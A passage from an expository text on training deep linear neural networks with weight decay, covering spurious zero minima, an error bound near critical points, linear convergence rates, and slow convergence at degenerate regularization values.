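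Ziyin and colleagues argue that standard starting weights can fall inside this region when the inputs predict the outputs only weakly. They trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on artificial tasks. When the signal was weak enough, the networks stayed at the zero solution, while a linear model without hidden layers did better. They also report that ResNet18, an image classifier, does no better than a constant prediction when weight decay is strong. Zero can be the global minimum under strong enough weight decay, so that result alone does not demonstrate a spurious minimum.

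### How fast training converges

Close to a critical point, a small gradient normally means that the weights are nearly there. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, make this precise for wide networks. They prove that there are constants ε and κ such that all weights within distance ε of the set of critical points satisfy

distance to the set ≤ κ · ‖gradient of F‖.

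The bound holds whenever λ is not a value at which solutions of the critical-point equation merge. It uses the distance to the whole set of critical points, so the directions that remain flat because of the rotations do not invalidate it.

Near a local minimum, the bound implies that gradient descent with small enough steps converges linearly, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, though this factor can be close to 1. With two weights, the curvature in the slowest direction is 4λ, so a step of size η multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 4ηλ. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, reducing the error tenfold takes about 5,800 steps. Most of those steps balance the weights, after the product has settled close to its final value.

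The bound does not describe how the weights get near a critical point, or which one they reach. It guarantees the same kind of rate near a spurious minimum as near a global one. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) addresses global convergence for gradient descent with weight decay on inverse problems. Its analysis also supports an earlier finding that the performance of very wide networks peaks after about 1/λ steps.

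Linear convergence can fail at the excluded values of λ. In the two-weight network with y = λ, the only critical point is the origin. At v = w = x, both derivatives are 2x³, so the gradient shrinks much faster than the distance to the origin. Under gradient flow, x then decreases only as 1/(2√t), so each further tenfold reduction in x takes a hundred times as long.
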